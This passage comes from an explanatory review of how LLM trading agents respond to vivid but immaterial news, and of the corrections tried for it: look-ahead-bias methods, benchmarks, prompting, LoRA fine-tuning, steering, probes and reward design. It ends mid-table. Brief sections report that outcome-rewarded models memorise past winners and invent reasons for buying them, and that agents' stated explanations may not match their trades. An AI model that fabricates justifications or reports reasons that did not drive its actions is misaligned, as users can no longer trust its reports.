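FINCAD roughly doubles the computing per word, because the model must process two prompts. It can also damage other abilities. With a fixed correction, DeepSeek-7B-Chat's accuracy on school arithmetic fell by 21.3 percentage points, though most of the other models' average scores on general tests changed little. The backtests used price summaries, so they did not show how the method affects an agent that reads news.

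Using FINCAD to remove the effect of memory could make an agent seem to overreact more than it does. The formula multiplies the scores from the full prompt by 1 + α, and a vivid story appears only in that prompt. If the lightning story adds 1 point to the score for "sell", the corrected score rises by 1.5 points when α is 0.5. Qwen2.5-14B's average α was 1.06, which would roughly double the effect of the story.

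Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, train two small models, one on the information to forget and one on the information to keep. They then add a multiple of the difference between the small models' scores to the main model's scores, without multiplying the main model's scores themselves. With a 27-billion-parameter main model and two 4-billion-parameter helpers, this takes about 30% more computing per word, not counting the computing needed to train the helpers. The method made the main model much less likely to name real past takeovers when asked to suggest a company to buy.

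This approach could suit a test based on a few famous events, because the tester knows which articles the model should forget. But it is sensitive to format, and the correction can go wrong if a helper predicts a bullet point where the main model is about to write a company's name.

### Filtering out remembered cases

A tester could try to identify contaminated forecasts and discard them instead of correcting them. Membership inference is a family of methods for guessing whether a text was in a model's training data, usually from how well the model predicts the text's words. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) applied five such methods to seven small models, using 42,800 prompts about 50 large American companies.

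Once Roy and colleagues put each model's scores on a common scale, the methods were about as good as guessing at identifying which models had a given date in their training data, with an AUC between 0.487 and 0.537. The original scores had produced an AUC of up to 0.99, largely by distinguishing one model from another. Some models assign higher probabilities to text in general than others do, and the seven models had different cutoffs, so a score that helped identify the model also helped predict which dates were in its training data.

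The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that filtering raised the Sharpe ratio by 49%, to 4.11. The second version withdraws that result. The original backtest had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to the filter. It had also treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive days, which inflated every Sharpe ratio by a factor of about 4.5. The filter had removed nothing on 57% of the stock-date pairs. With these errors corrected, no filter beat the unfiltered forecasts after adjusting for risk, and dropping the weakest model worked better than any filter.

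The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the methods might work better on larger ones that memorise more. Until someone shows that they do, asking the model directly for the outcome, as Gao and colleagues and Wang did, is a better-supported check. It takes one extra call per event.

### Inventing the event

A model cannot remember the outcome of an event that never happened, which is partly why Harris's analysts invented their events. Invented news is a serious drawback in most trading tests because there is no real price reaction to score the agent against. A test of irrelevant news does not need one, because the correct change in the estimate of the company's value is zero.

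The prompt's date still matters. If a tester adds an invented lightning strike to a prompt from 2022, the model may know how the company's shares moved that month. This could make the agent less sensitive to anything in the news, though it would not create a false reaction, because the model has the same knowledge with or without the story. The model might also notice that it has never read about the strike. Both problems disappear if the rest of the prompt comes from after the model's release.

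An invented story can still resemble a famous one. If a small biotechnology company's drug makes tumours in mice disappear, a model will probably associate the story with EntreMed, whatever the company is called. To avoid this, the tester can change the industry and the details while keeping the financial stakes and the tone the same.

A matched pair of this kind, with one famous false alarm that really happened and one invented equivalent, would also measure how much memory makes an agent look better than it is. Suppose the real shares did not move, and the agent lowers its forecast by 0.6% after the real event and by 3% after the invented one. The weighted-average formula then gives a γL of 0.8, and the 3% drop is the better estimate of how the agent will react to the next false alarm.

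## What agents did with news in trading tests

No published trading test appears to include such a matched pair. Researchers have instead recorded how agents trade on real news, then removed, swapped or added headlines to see what changes. Much of this evidence comes from rta-bench-1 and from Wang's tests around earnings announcements and bad news, which use the same 56 stocks. The agents in rta-bench-1 made decisions once a week and showed no significant alpha.

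### Buying on good news

To find out what the agents in rta-bench-1 responded to, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* rebuilt every prompt and checked whether the agent bought each stock it did not already own. The paper then used a regression to estimate how each number in the prompt changed the chance of a purchase.

One of those numbers was a news score, which the benchmark's software calculates from a list of positive and negative finance words, giving more weight to recent or confirmed stories. A story counts as confirmed if it appears in a regulatory filing, the company's own release or two independent outlets. The software also merges reports of the same event, so thirty articles about the lightning strike would count as one confirmed story.

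All five models that traded actively were more likely to buy stocks with high news scores. The average chance of buying a stock at each decision was 3.0%, and raising its news score by one standard deviation added between 0.3 and 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model and whether it saw company names. Unusually heavy trading volume also made a purchase significantly more likely in six of the nine combinations of model and whether names were shown. Neither the news score nor volume was useful for forecasting returns. Their rank correlations with a stock's return relative to SPY over the next five days were 0.004 and 0.015, respectively.

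The volume result resembles what Barber and Odean found in individual investors, who tend to buy stocks that get their attention. The news result is harder to call overreaction, because the correlation covers only returns from the next morning's open, after most investors have responded. The agents may also have followed the score in their prompt without judging the headlines.

The agents did distinguish between types of good news. The table shows the percentage of available stocks that each model bought, by the news in its prompt:

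| Model | Good earnings or guidance news | Other good news | No good news |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.5 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.6 | 10.5 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.3 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

All five agents bought on good news about earnings and guidance 1.5 to 2.8 times as often as on other good news. This preference seems sensible, because in 2026 earnings and guidance news moved the 56 stocks by an average of 0.88% in the expected direction by the next day's close, compared with 0.21% for other news.

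This is some evidence that the agents can tell relevant news from irrelevant news, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the headlines from that of everything else in the prompt. A stock with good earnings news often also has a sharp price rise and heavy volume, so the agents might have bought many of the same stocks without the headlines. "Other good news" also includes mergers and large contracts, which can matter a lot to a company's value. An agent could show the same preference and still overreact to irrelevant events, for example by buying a pump maker's shares after a film star visits its factory.

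### Taking the headlines away

The study then had GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade the same periods without any news, and again with each company's headlines attached to a different company. It ran each version 18 times and paired those runs with ordinary runs of the same model, period and random seed.

In the ordinary runs, the agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. Without news, their total return was 0.3 percentage points lower on average (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). With news about the wrong companies, it was 2.2 points lower (−5.3 to +1.1). Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, and the individual trades were no worse.

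The headlines therefore gave the agents no measurable advantage, but the agents may still have acted on them. Suppose an agent buys after every cheerful headline. Swapping the headlines between companies would make it buy different stocks, but if headlines don't predict returns, it would earn about the same. A better check would be whether agents bought the stocks that were wrongly given cheerful headlines. The recorded orders could show this, but the published comparison covers only returns, trade quality and risk.

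The news seems to have changed how much of their capital the agents held in stocks. Without the news, Luna held 13.9 percentage points more in stocks and Gemini held 6.4 points less. The average change of 3.8 points was not statistically significant, so a tester who looked only at the average would have missed these possible opposite effects.

In a smaller study with nine stocks and index funds, Luna traded without headlines but kept the news score and the software's warnings about events such as fraud investigations. This time it held 4.3 points less in stocks (−6.9 to −1.6), not more. The two studies used different stock lists, so the comparison is rough, but the score and warnings may have led Luna to hold less in stocks in the main runs. A test that inserts the lightning story into a prompt could therefore miss part of the reaction unless the software also recalculates its scores and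 warnings.

Another version added headlines published between the market's close and midnight, with orders still filled at the next open. This is look-ahead bias if the agent decides at the close, but not if it decides at midnight. The later headlines did not raise returns. The worst five-day loss grew by 1.1 points (0.4 to 1.8) and was larger in 17 of the 18 pairs.

The agents' worst five-day loss was larger with fresh headlines than in ordinary runs, but it was also 0.8 points larger without news and 0.6 points larger with the wrong companies' news. The study compared all three versions with the same ordinary runs, which may have had unusually small losses by chance. The result therefore doesn't establish that fresh headlines led the agents into risky trades.

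### Bad headlines and the 2020 crash

The agents showed little sign of panic selling in response to bad headlines, because they sold at almost the same rate whether or not they could read them. Among holdings in stocks for which a headline had reported a new, bad fact in the previous 72 hours, the agents sold 31.4% when they could read the headlines and 31.2% when they couldn't. Falling prices were probably enough to prompt most of these sales.

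The headlines may have had more effect on the holdings without bad news. Agents sold 20.3% of these stocks when given headlines and 23.7% when not. Perhaps agents were less likely to sell a falling stock when they could see that nothing bad had happened, but the study gives no margin of error for this difference.

Over the next 20 trading days, the holdings with bad news beat SPY by 1.09%, about as much as all the stocks the agents bought (1.01%) and all those they sold (0.94%). The gain may not be a recovery from an excessive fall, because most stocks on the benchmark's list, which was chosen in hindsight, did well whatever the news.

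Luna reacted very differently in Wang and Saxena's experiment, where it usually sold all or nearly all its shares after one unsourced report of an investigation. That prompt contained only one stock and one headline. In rta-bench-1, a headline could be three days old and appeared alongside news and prices for 55 other stocks. A test with one headline may therefore greatly overstate how strongly an agent would react to the same headline in an ordinary feed.

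Wang and Saxena also used a simulated market to show how agents that sell their entire positions can collectively overreact to true news. In the simulation, a company's value fell by 8%. With 400 agents trading as the models had in the experiment, the price dropped to between 9.6% and 11.1% below the new value before recovering.

The agents in rta-bench-1 sold heavily in the 2020 crash. On average, they had 69% of their capital in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February and 14% at its low on 23 March. By the end of June they had returned to only 42%, so they missed much of the recovery.

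The frightening news in those weeks does not seem to have caused the selling. Luna and Gemini cut their stock allocation from 90% to 11% with headlines and from 95% to 8% without them. They lost 16.6% with headlines and 15.9% without (95% interval for the difference −3.2 to +2.3 points). The prompt without headlines still contained falling prices, a measure of expected volatility and a label for market conditions.

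The agents could still have overreacted to those prices, but the outcome doesn't show whether they did. SPY lost about a third of its value in 23 trading days, so selling spared the agents a large part of the loss, and nobody knew in March that the market would reach a new high by August. Their slow return to stocks was costly, but it is better evidence of poor market timing than of overreaction to news.

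### An agent that sees overreaction everywhere

Wang asked the agents directly about overreaction. The test used 409 cases where a stock fell at least 3% on a day with new bad news. One version split the judgement into four separate calls to the model, the last of which decided whether to buy the stock and hold it for 20 trading days.

When the agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash could see company names, it judged 368 of 385 falls to be larger than the news justified and bought 96% of the 409 drops. Hiding the names hardly changed these results. Luna judged 268 of the 385 falls too large and bought 72% of the drops. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most falls to be about the right size and bought just over half of the drops.

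None of these agents chose clearly better than a rule that bought every drop. That rule beat the average of the 56 stocks by 0.94% over 20 days, mostly because of 2020. When the agents were given company names, Gemini's purchases beat the average by 1.10%, Luna's by 1.30% and Haiku's by 1.53%, but chance could explain all the differences from the rule. On the 53 drops from July 2026 onwards, after every model's training cutoff, the rule trailed the average by 0.36%.

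Gemini called 368 of the 385 falls overreactions, or 96%, so its verdicts can't be much help in choosing between them. Suppose investors really overreacted to half of the falls, or about 193. Even if Gemini's 368 included all of those, only 52% of the 368 would be real overreactions, compared with 50% if it had called every fall an overreaction. In the actual data, the falls that Gemini, Luna and Haiku called overreactions were followed by somewhat better returns than the rest, but the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison is especially weak for Gemini because it left only 17 falls in the other group.

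Taken literally, Gemini's estimates show that the agent underreacts to bad news. It judged 96% of the falls too large, so it must give bad news less weight than other investors do. Investors may sometimes have overreacted, but in far fewer than 96% of cases. Within 20 trading days, the price had regained at least half of the first day's fall in 47.0% of cases and had fallen a further 10% in 31.2%.

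The wording of the question could produce this result without any overreaction. Wang asked how large a fall "this news alone" justified, then had the agent compare that with the whole day's fall, which also includes the market's movement. Suppose the market drops 4% on the day of the loan notice. The pump maker's beta of 1.2 accounts for a fall of 4.8%, and the notice justifies another 2%, so the shares fall 6.8%. An agent that correctly estimates 2% for the notice would have to answer that the fall was larger, and the test would wrongly record an overreaction. Subtracting the market's effect first would avoid this problem.

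The agents also bought less often after price drops when they made the decision in one call instead of four, with the same headlines and prices. In the single-call version, Gemini bought only 28% of the drops and sold 42% short, while Luna's purchases fell from 72% to 21%. Much of the change may have occurred because the four-call version's prompt already included the model's statement that a fall was excessive when it decided whether to buy. Neither version reliably earned more. Adding the step "Has the market overreacted?" may therefore make an agent buy more often without improving its judgment of news.

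Wang also gave the single-call Luna agent 600 drops without clearly good or bad news. With names visible, it bought 30% of these and 21% of the drops with bad news. Bad news seems to have made Luna less likely to buy, as one would expect if it treated the news as material. But the drops without clearly good or bad news beat the 56-stock average by only 0.17%, compared with 0.94% for those with bad news, so favoring them did not help.

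The other test covered 598 earnings announcements. The agent opened its position on the trading day before the market's reaction and closed it at the end of the reaction day, so it had to decide before the results were public. Luna bought in 97% of its trades, and Llama 3.2 3B bought before at least 589 of the 598 announcements in every version. Buying before every announcement earned 71.2 basis points per announcement in 2020 and lost 32.6 in 2026, and the agents' results followed the same pattern.

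After correction for the number of comparisons, no agent significantly beat the simple rules, and a logistic regression on the same numbers did at least as well as the agents. This shows that the agents lacked forecasting skill, not that they overreacted to earnings news, because the earnings results weren't yet public.

In one variation, Wang had Gemini decide from its own summary of the market's expectations instead of from the headlines. Without company names, Gemini bought before 296 announcements when using the summary, compared with 259 when using the headlines, and earned 18.6 basis points less per announcement (0.5 to 37.0 less). Lee and colleagues had found that summaries of company documents can change a model's judgement, and this summary seems to have made the agent more likely to buy.

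### Agents that read trending stories

*CN-Buzz2Portfolio* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the news feed most like the one carrying the lightning story. It consists of the 20 top trending stories each day from four Chinese financial news platforms, and mixes government policy and company news with social events and clickbait. One model call selects the financially relevant events, a second assesses what they mean for the market, and a third uses those conclusions and past prices to adjust a portfolio of funds.

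Nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, traded through 2024 and the first half of 2025. One task used broad funds covering shares, bonds and gold, and the other used funds for particular industries. Chen and colleagues varied the number of stories from none to 20. Averaging their published returns over the nine models gives:

| Return (%) | No news | 5 stories | 10 stories | 20 stories |
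|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Broad funds, 2024 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| Industry funds, 2024 | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| Broad funds, first half of 2025 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Industry funds, first half of 2025 | 8.6 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the stronger models do best with five or ten stories, and that performance often drops at 20 because entertainment gossip gets through the filter. The averages don't support this, since 20 stories did better than ten in three of the four rows. DeepSeek-V3, their example of the decline, went from 9.3% with ten stories to 3.9% with 20 when it traded broad funds in 2024, but from 7.0% to 15.4% when it traded industry funds that year.

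They also suggest that news misled the agents in the directionless market of 2025, but the results differed by type of fund. All nine models earned more without news than with ten stories when trading industry funds, while seven of the nine earned less without news when trading broad funds over the same months. Because the nine models faced the same market, even a unanimous result could reflect a few price moves that happened to suit one approach.

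Another of their explanations is that large models may "over-react to noise". In 2025 the small Qwen3-32B gained 13.6% on broad funds, while the larger Qwen3-Max gained 6.5%. But neither model received news in that comparison, so any overreaction must have been to prices. On industry funds, also without news, the larger model gained 9.1% and the smaller one 2.3%.

The researchers describe one trade that looks like excessive enthusiasm. On 30 September 2024, during a rally set off by Chinese government stimulus, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that one share index looked overbought but kept its holding, and it put another 5,000 yuan into a technology fund. Prices fell sharply after the October holiday. However, the stimulus was material news, and a single trade chosen because it went wrong cannot show that the agent habitually overreacts.

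The experiment can't isolate the effect of gossip, because a longer list adds relevant stories along with irrelevant ones. A tester could keep the same five policy stories and add either 15 pieces of celebrity gossip or 15 dull notices. Any systematic difference between the two portfolios would then come from the irrelevant stories.

### Being on the list

The clearest evidence that attention changes agents' trades doesn't involve news. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied agents that customers had set up to trade cryptocurrency futures between June and August 2026. Most ran on the model Qwen3.7-Plus and traded with pretend money at live prices. The agents' prompts listed nine of about 100 available contracts: the three biggest risers, the three biggest fallers and the three most heavily traded.

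These nine attracted 46.5% of new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. Many trading strategies favour contracts with large price moves, so this alone does not prove that the list mattered. Barton and colleagues therefore compared the third-biggest riser, which appeared on the list, with the fourth, which did not. Market conditions for the two were nearly identical, but the agents chose the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth (95% interval 1.49 to 2.06).

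The difference between third and fourth place has almost no bearing on what a contract is worth, so most of the extra trading is an overreaction to presentation. It may arise in the same way as the buying that Barber and Odean observed, because an agent tends to consider the options it is shown. A feed of "viral stocks" could therefore lead an agent to trade the pump maker's shares even if it judges the lightning story correctly.

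Newer models trading stocks did not show much skill either. Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, gave 200 agents $100,000 each in pretend money and let them trade at live prices from 1 to 9 October 2026. The agents used Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only 35 beat the S&P 500 fund SPY, though seven trading days are too few to measure skill. All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten that could not see other agents' messages. Because the agents shared models, instructions and sources of news, the experiment cannot show how much of the agreement came from the news.

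An experiment by Fayaz and colleagues shows why a tester shouldn't rely on an agent's explanations. In the groups that shared a message board, they varied the order in which the agents started each morning, so that only some could read another agent's latest post. Seeing the post made an agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to repeat a phrase of at least eight words from it. The estimated increase in the chance that the two agents made the same trade that morning was 2.4 points, with an interval from −4.1 to +9.3. An agent may likewise mention a vivid event, such as lightning, in its explanation without having changed its position because of it.

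## Training agents to discount irrelevant news

To train an agent not to sell the pump maker's shares after the lightning strike, a developer needs examples of news paired with the right response. Market prices supply millions of examples at no cost, but an agent that learns from them will also learn investors' overreactions. Analysts can label news directly, but their time is expensive and they disagree with one another. A formula can give the best possible forecast, but only for problems much simpler than predicting a company's future.

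For immaterial news, the developer has another option, because the agent should act as it would have without the item. The developer can record the agent's position with the lightning story removed, then train it to take the same position with the story included. No published study appears to have trained a trading agent this way. An agent trained only on such examples could learn to ignore all news, so the training set would also need material items, and the developer would still have to use prices, analysts or formulas to determine the right responses to those.

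### Asking the model to be rational

The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bini and colleagues told twelve models, the newest from 2024, to think of themselves as rational investors who maximise expected utility. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and by 3.3 points on questions about beliefs, though the evidence for the second gain is weak.

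Longer instructions did not help. On three questions about risk, a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not improve the answers. A summary of the mistakes people typically make, with an instruction to avoid them, cut rational answers by about 29 points and raised human-like mistakes by about 20 points. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but describing a mistake may also make a model more likely to make it. A prompt that lists examples of distracting news could backfire in the same way.

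*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* tested two prompts on Qwen3-32B, an open model, as it forecast next month's returns for S&P 500 stocks from their past returns. Without special instructions, each extra percentage point of return last month raised the forecast by 0.39 points. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor increased this effect to 0.43 points. Explaining the tendency to extrapolate recent trends, and telling the model to avoid it, reduced the effect to 0.23 points. In the actual data, higher returns tended to precede slightly lower ones, so even with the better prompt, the forecasts still moved in the wrong direction. The newest models may follow such instructions more closely, but a developer should check this with paired tests.

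### Fine-tuning on calculated forecasts

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of chosen examples. The study used a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights (its parameters) unchanged and adds a small correction to them:

> new weights = original weights + B × A

Training changes only B and A, which are two narrow tables of numbers. A layer with a 5,000 × 5,000 table of weights contains 25 million numbers, but if B is 5,000 × 16 and A is 16 × 5,000, B and A together contain only 160,000. This makes training cheap (a few hundred dollars in this case) and reduces the risk of damaging the model's other abilities.

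The training examples came from random series like those in Bini and colleagues' forecasting task, where the best forecast is a fixed fraction of the latest value. The researchers trained the model on about 30,000 such forecasts, with fractions from 0 to 1, and tested it on new series.

When the fraction is 0, the latest value, like the lightning strike, carries no information about what comes next, however dramatic it is. When the fraction is 0.8, most of the latest move will persist. A model that can tell these cases apart should make nearly constant forecasts in the first and widely varying ones in the second. The table compares the standard deviation of the model's one-step forecasts with that of the best forecasts, which are calculated from the rule behind each series.

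| Fraction that persists | Best forecasts | Before training | After training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

Training reduced the model's reactions most where the latest value was least informative, and kept them large where a large reaction was justified. This is the best evidence so far that training can help a model distinguish informative values from uninformative ones, and not just make it react less to everything. Before training, the slope of forecast errors on forecast revisions was between −0.46 and −0.26, and a negative slope indicates overreaction. After training, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero for every fraction.

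The training only partly succeeded. When the fraction was 0, the trained model's forecasts two steps ahead averaged 6.0, although the best forecast was 0. The test series used the same six fractions as the training series, so the experiment did not test the model on a new kind of problem.

Real stock returns have no such formula, so the researchers trained another version on actual subsequent returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on data from 2016 to 2024. An extra point of return last month now lowered the model's forecast by 0.120 points, compared with a fall of 0.048 points in actual returns. The model had previously forecast higher returns for recent winners, but now it overestimated how much they would reverse, possibly because reversals were stronger in the training years.

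The new forecasts predicted returns slightly, whereas the old ones had predicted them in the wrong direction. But the average forecast rose from 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average return, to 2.9%, or about 41% a year. A tester who checked only for extrapolation would have missed this new error.

Neither experiment included news. A developer repeating the first one with news could generate the random series in seconds, but would have to write and check thousands of stories like the one about the lightning strike.

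### Adjusting the model from inside

As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Steering changes these numbers while the model runs, without retraining it. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers can turn one feature up or down and convert the result back into activations.

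Researchers had Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model from 2024, label 2.1 million Reuters alerts about American companies as positive or negative for the share price. Without any intervention, the model labeled 67.6% positive. Turning down an internal feature linked to positive sentiment gradually lowered this share to 58.4%, and turning it up raised it to 77.4%. When the researchers instead told the model in the prompt to be less optimistic, it labeled at most 0.2% of the alerts positive.

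That collapse is the closest published example of a correction that suppresses too much. An agent with this prompt would never buy in response to a film star's visit to the pump factory, but it would also fail to react to a large new order. The Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on the labels fell from 4.24 to 0.28 and 1.67 at the two most extreme prompt settings, whereas steering the feature downwards raised it to 4.51.

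Steering seems to have changed the model's threshold for calling news positive more than it improved the model's judgement. The published averages imply that the alerts the steered model reclassified as negative had a mean same-day return of about 0.3%, close to the average for all alerts. These alerts were not bad news, but the model could only answer "positive" or "negative". Neither answer is correct for irrelevant news, such as a company's new stationery supplier, so making the model more or less optimistic cannot correct the error.

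Optimism also differs from sensitivity to drama, so a developer applying the method to the lightning strike would have to find a feature that responds to vividness, turn it down, and check that the agent still reacted to the loan notice.

In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues include availability, the tendency to judge events as more likely when they come to mind easily, in a family of biases they call "information processing and salience". But they acknowledge that their benchmark does not cover availability. Its test for this family measures sensitivity to order, by checking whether a model's choice between two options changes when the options swap places. The choice changed in 30% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. Prompts that warned against the bias changed accuracy on this family by only about one percentage point.

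They also tried steering. They ran the model on many pairs of prompts, one meant to encourage a bias and the other to discourage it, and took the average difference in activations as the direction of the bias. They then subtracted a multiple of it:

> new activations = activations − α × bias direction

The prompts for the salience family mention vivid and recent events. However, even the prompt meant to encourage the bias contains a warning that such events "often feel more frequent or likely than they actually are", so the two prompts may not differ much in how far they encourage the model to trust vivid examples.

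Steering reduced the measured bias by 28.4% on average in Llama and Qwen, but random directions worked almost as well. Across all families of bias, the learned directions reduced it by only 1.6% more, and a direction learned from one family worked about as well on the others. This suggests that much of the improvement came from disturbing the model in general rather than removing a particular bias. Steering against the salience family also lowered Qwen's average score on 25 general tests by 10.8 percentage points, though Llama's average loss from steering was less than one point.

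Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give their customers. But some providers offer fine-tuning as a service, and Zheng used such a service to train copies of GPT-4o mini.

### Reading materiality from the activations

A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and train a separate filter to decide which news it sees. The filter must do more than check whether an article is about the right company. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) describes a filter that keeps sentences relevant to a company's products, finances, operations, lawsuits and similar topics. A sentence about a lightning strike at headquarters could easily pass. The same system merges repeated headlines but counts the outlets that carried each one, to use as a weight later. A lightning story carried by thirty outlets could therefore still get extra weight.

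Huerta trained a filter to identify material news, again judged by how volatile the shares were over the next five days. The filter is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Llama 3.1 8B processes a prompt containing the company's ticker and a headline. The probe then multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in the model's final activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Huerta trained the probe on 45,672 articles from 2025 and tested it on 15,020 articles published after 18 March 2026.

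The probe's AUC was 0.728, compared with 0.541 when Huerta asked the model how likely the headline was to cause unusual volatility. The activations therefore contained useful information that was missing from the model's answers. But only 13.0% of the articles the probe flagged were material, compared with 7.2% of all articles. In 1,000 articles, the probe would catch 42 of the 72 material ones and raise about 281 false alarms. Asking the model directly would catch 40 and raise about 395 false alarms.

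The probe may also have learned which companies are volatile instead of which news matters. In Huerta's data, 10.8% of technology articles counted as material but none of the energy articles did, so a filter that saw only the ticker could have done better than chance, but Huerta did not test one. Results within sectors were uneven. In a breakdown of 490 test articles, the AUC was 0.744 for communication services and 0.449 for financial services, though financial services had only two material articles. Technology had about 20, the most of any sector, and its AUC was 0.611.

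The results for longer periods also fit this explanation. When Huerta measured volatility over 20 days instead of five, the AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.90. The effect of a single headline should be harder to detect over a longer period, but the difference between a volatile company and a steady one should be clearer. A fairer test would compare articles about the same company, such as the lightning story and the loan notice.

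### Rewarding profitable decisions

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. The method works well in mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right. A program can also check whether a trade made money, but a profitable trade may just have been lucky.

The choice of reward matters even with plenty of data. Suppose that after the lightning strike the pump maker's shares rise or fall by 1.5% with equal probability, for unrelated reasons. One agent forecasts no change and does nothing, while another forecasts a 1.5% fall and sells short.

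| Reward | Forecast of no change | Forecast of a 1.5% fall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average profit before costs | 0 | 0 |
| Average score for direction and size, out of 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Average squared forecast error (lower is better) | 2.25 | 4.5 |

A reward based on profit scores the two agents equally, so apart from trading costs it gives the model no reason to stop reacting to irrelevant news. Squared error correctly ranks the agent that ignored the lightning higher. The score for direction and size ranks the agent that overreacted higher, because a forecast of zero earns nothing.

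Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, used that kind of score to train models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The models could look up prices, indicators and news, then had to forecast a stock's return over the next 1 to 126 trading days. A forecast in the wrong direction earns nothing. One in the right direction earns:

> score = 100 × 2 × smaller move ÷ (forecast move + actual move)

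Guo and colleagues first trained two models on examples of good investigations, then used reinforcement learning. A forecast of +3% scores 75 if the shares rise 5%. On 396 test cases from May 2025 to June 2026, the smaller model's score rose from 24.0 to 47.0 and the larger one's from 27.4 to 54.7. The best commercial or open model without this training, GLM-5.3, scored 52.4.

About four fifths of the improvement came from predicting the size of price moves more accurately, and the rest came from predicting their direction better. Removing the news lowered the smaller model's score by only 2.7 points. The test cases were also easier than an ordinary feed, because the researchers kept only those where the evidence available at the time supported the later share price move. When they tested all 412 candidates from the latest period, the larger model scored 35.2. The smaller one scored 25.9,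 below the 28.3 scored by a simple rule that follows recent price trends.

Forecasts should be smaller than actual moves when most of a move is unpredictable. If the evidence explains 1% of the variation in returns, the best forecasts vary only a tenth as much as the returns do. Guo and colleagues nevertheless count it as a weakness that untrained models forecast much smaller moves than occurred. For GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the typical forecast was a little under 40% of the actual move. Larger forecasts may be justified for cases chosen because they were predictable, but with an ordinary news feed, the same reward would train an agent to overreact.

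Other researchers try to separate good decisions from lucky ones. *Trading-R1* (2025) trains a model in stages, first to structure an investment case, then to support it with evidence, and finally to make decisions based on market outcomes. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, argue that this method still depends too much on outcomes, because a model rewarded only for returns tends to memorise the stocks that did well during training and invent reasons for buying them.

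Their alternative has a second model check whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the evidence. The average of the three scores, s, runs from 0 to 1 and changes the reward:

> reward after a gain = return × (0.5 + s)
>
> reward after a loss = return × (2 − s)

A 4% gain earns a reward of 5.6 if the reasoning score s is 0.9, but 2.8 if s is 0.2. A 4% loss brings a penalty of 4.4 if s is 0.9 and 7.2 if s is 0.2. Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a year of Chinese market news and report that the method made the model rely less on stocks it had memorised as winners.

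The check can detect an invented reason, but not necessarily an irrelevant one. An agent could write that lightning struck the headquarters, that the video was alarming investors, and that it should therefore sell. The facts are true and the decision follows from them, so s could be high. If the shares then happened to fall, the formula would increase the reward for overreacting. A fourth score measuring how much the event changes the company's value would address this, but it would require the materiality labels that the developer was trying to do without.

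Noise would slow learning even with a better reward. With the pump maker's usual daily variation, a developer needs about 70 independent events to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.5% effect. Over the ten-day period that Sun and colleagues use, the number rises to about 700. A model can pool events of many kinds, but with so much noise it can also learn connections that don't exist. *Exploring the Synergy of Quantitative Factors and Newsflow Representations* (2025) raises this risk for less relevant text and suggests using language models to filter the news first.

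*FinSMART* (2026) applies such a filter before using market reactions to train a model that judges the sentiment of news. It discards articles when the model does not give a clear sentiment label. Filtering makes the reward less noisy, but it may remove some of the dull and ambiguous articles that an agent needs to learn to ignore.

### Telling discrimination from timidity

An agent trained to ignore noise may start ignoring small details that matter. Most of Harris's agents dismissed a change from "around 20%" to "up to 20%" as old news, and such training could make details like this even easier to miss. Limits outside the model can cap a bad trade, but they cannot make the agent pay attention to a loan notice it has learned to skip.

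Training can also teach the agent a shortcut. If every immaterial story in the training set is vivid and every material one is dull, the agent may learn to ignore anything dramatic, including an explosion at the company's only factory. If the immaterial stories are all about accidents and celebrities, it may learn to ignore those subjects but still react to a viral argument over the company's logo. The training set should contain dull and vivid versions of both material and immaterial news, and the test should use kinds of events the agent never saw in training.

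The false-positive rate alone cannot show whether the training worked. The table shows the invented agent used earlier to separate vividness from materiality, followed by three possible results of training it. The figures are average moves in percentage points of capital, and the agent trades when a move reaches two points.

| | Before training | All moves halved | Two points off every move | Better discrimination |
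|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
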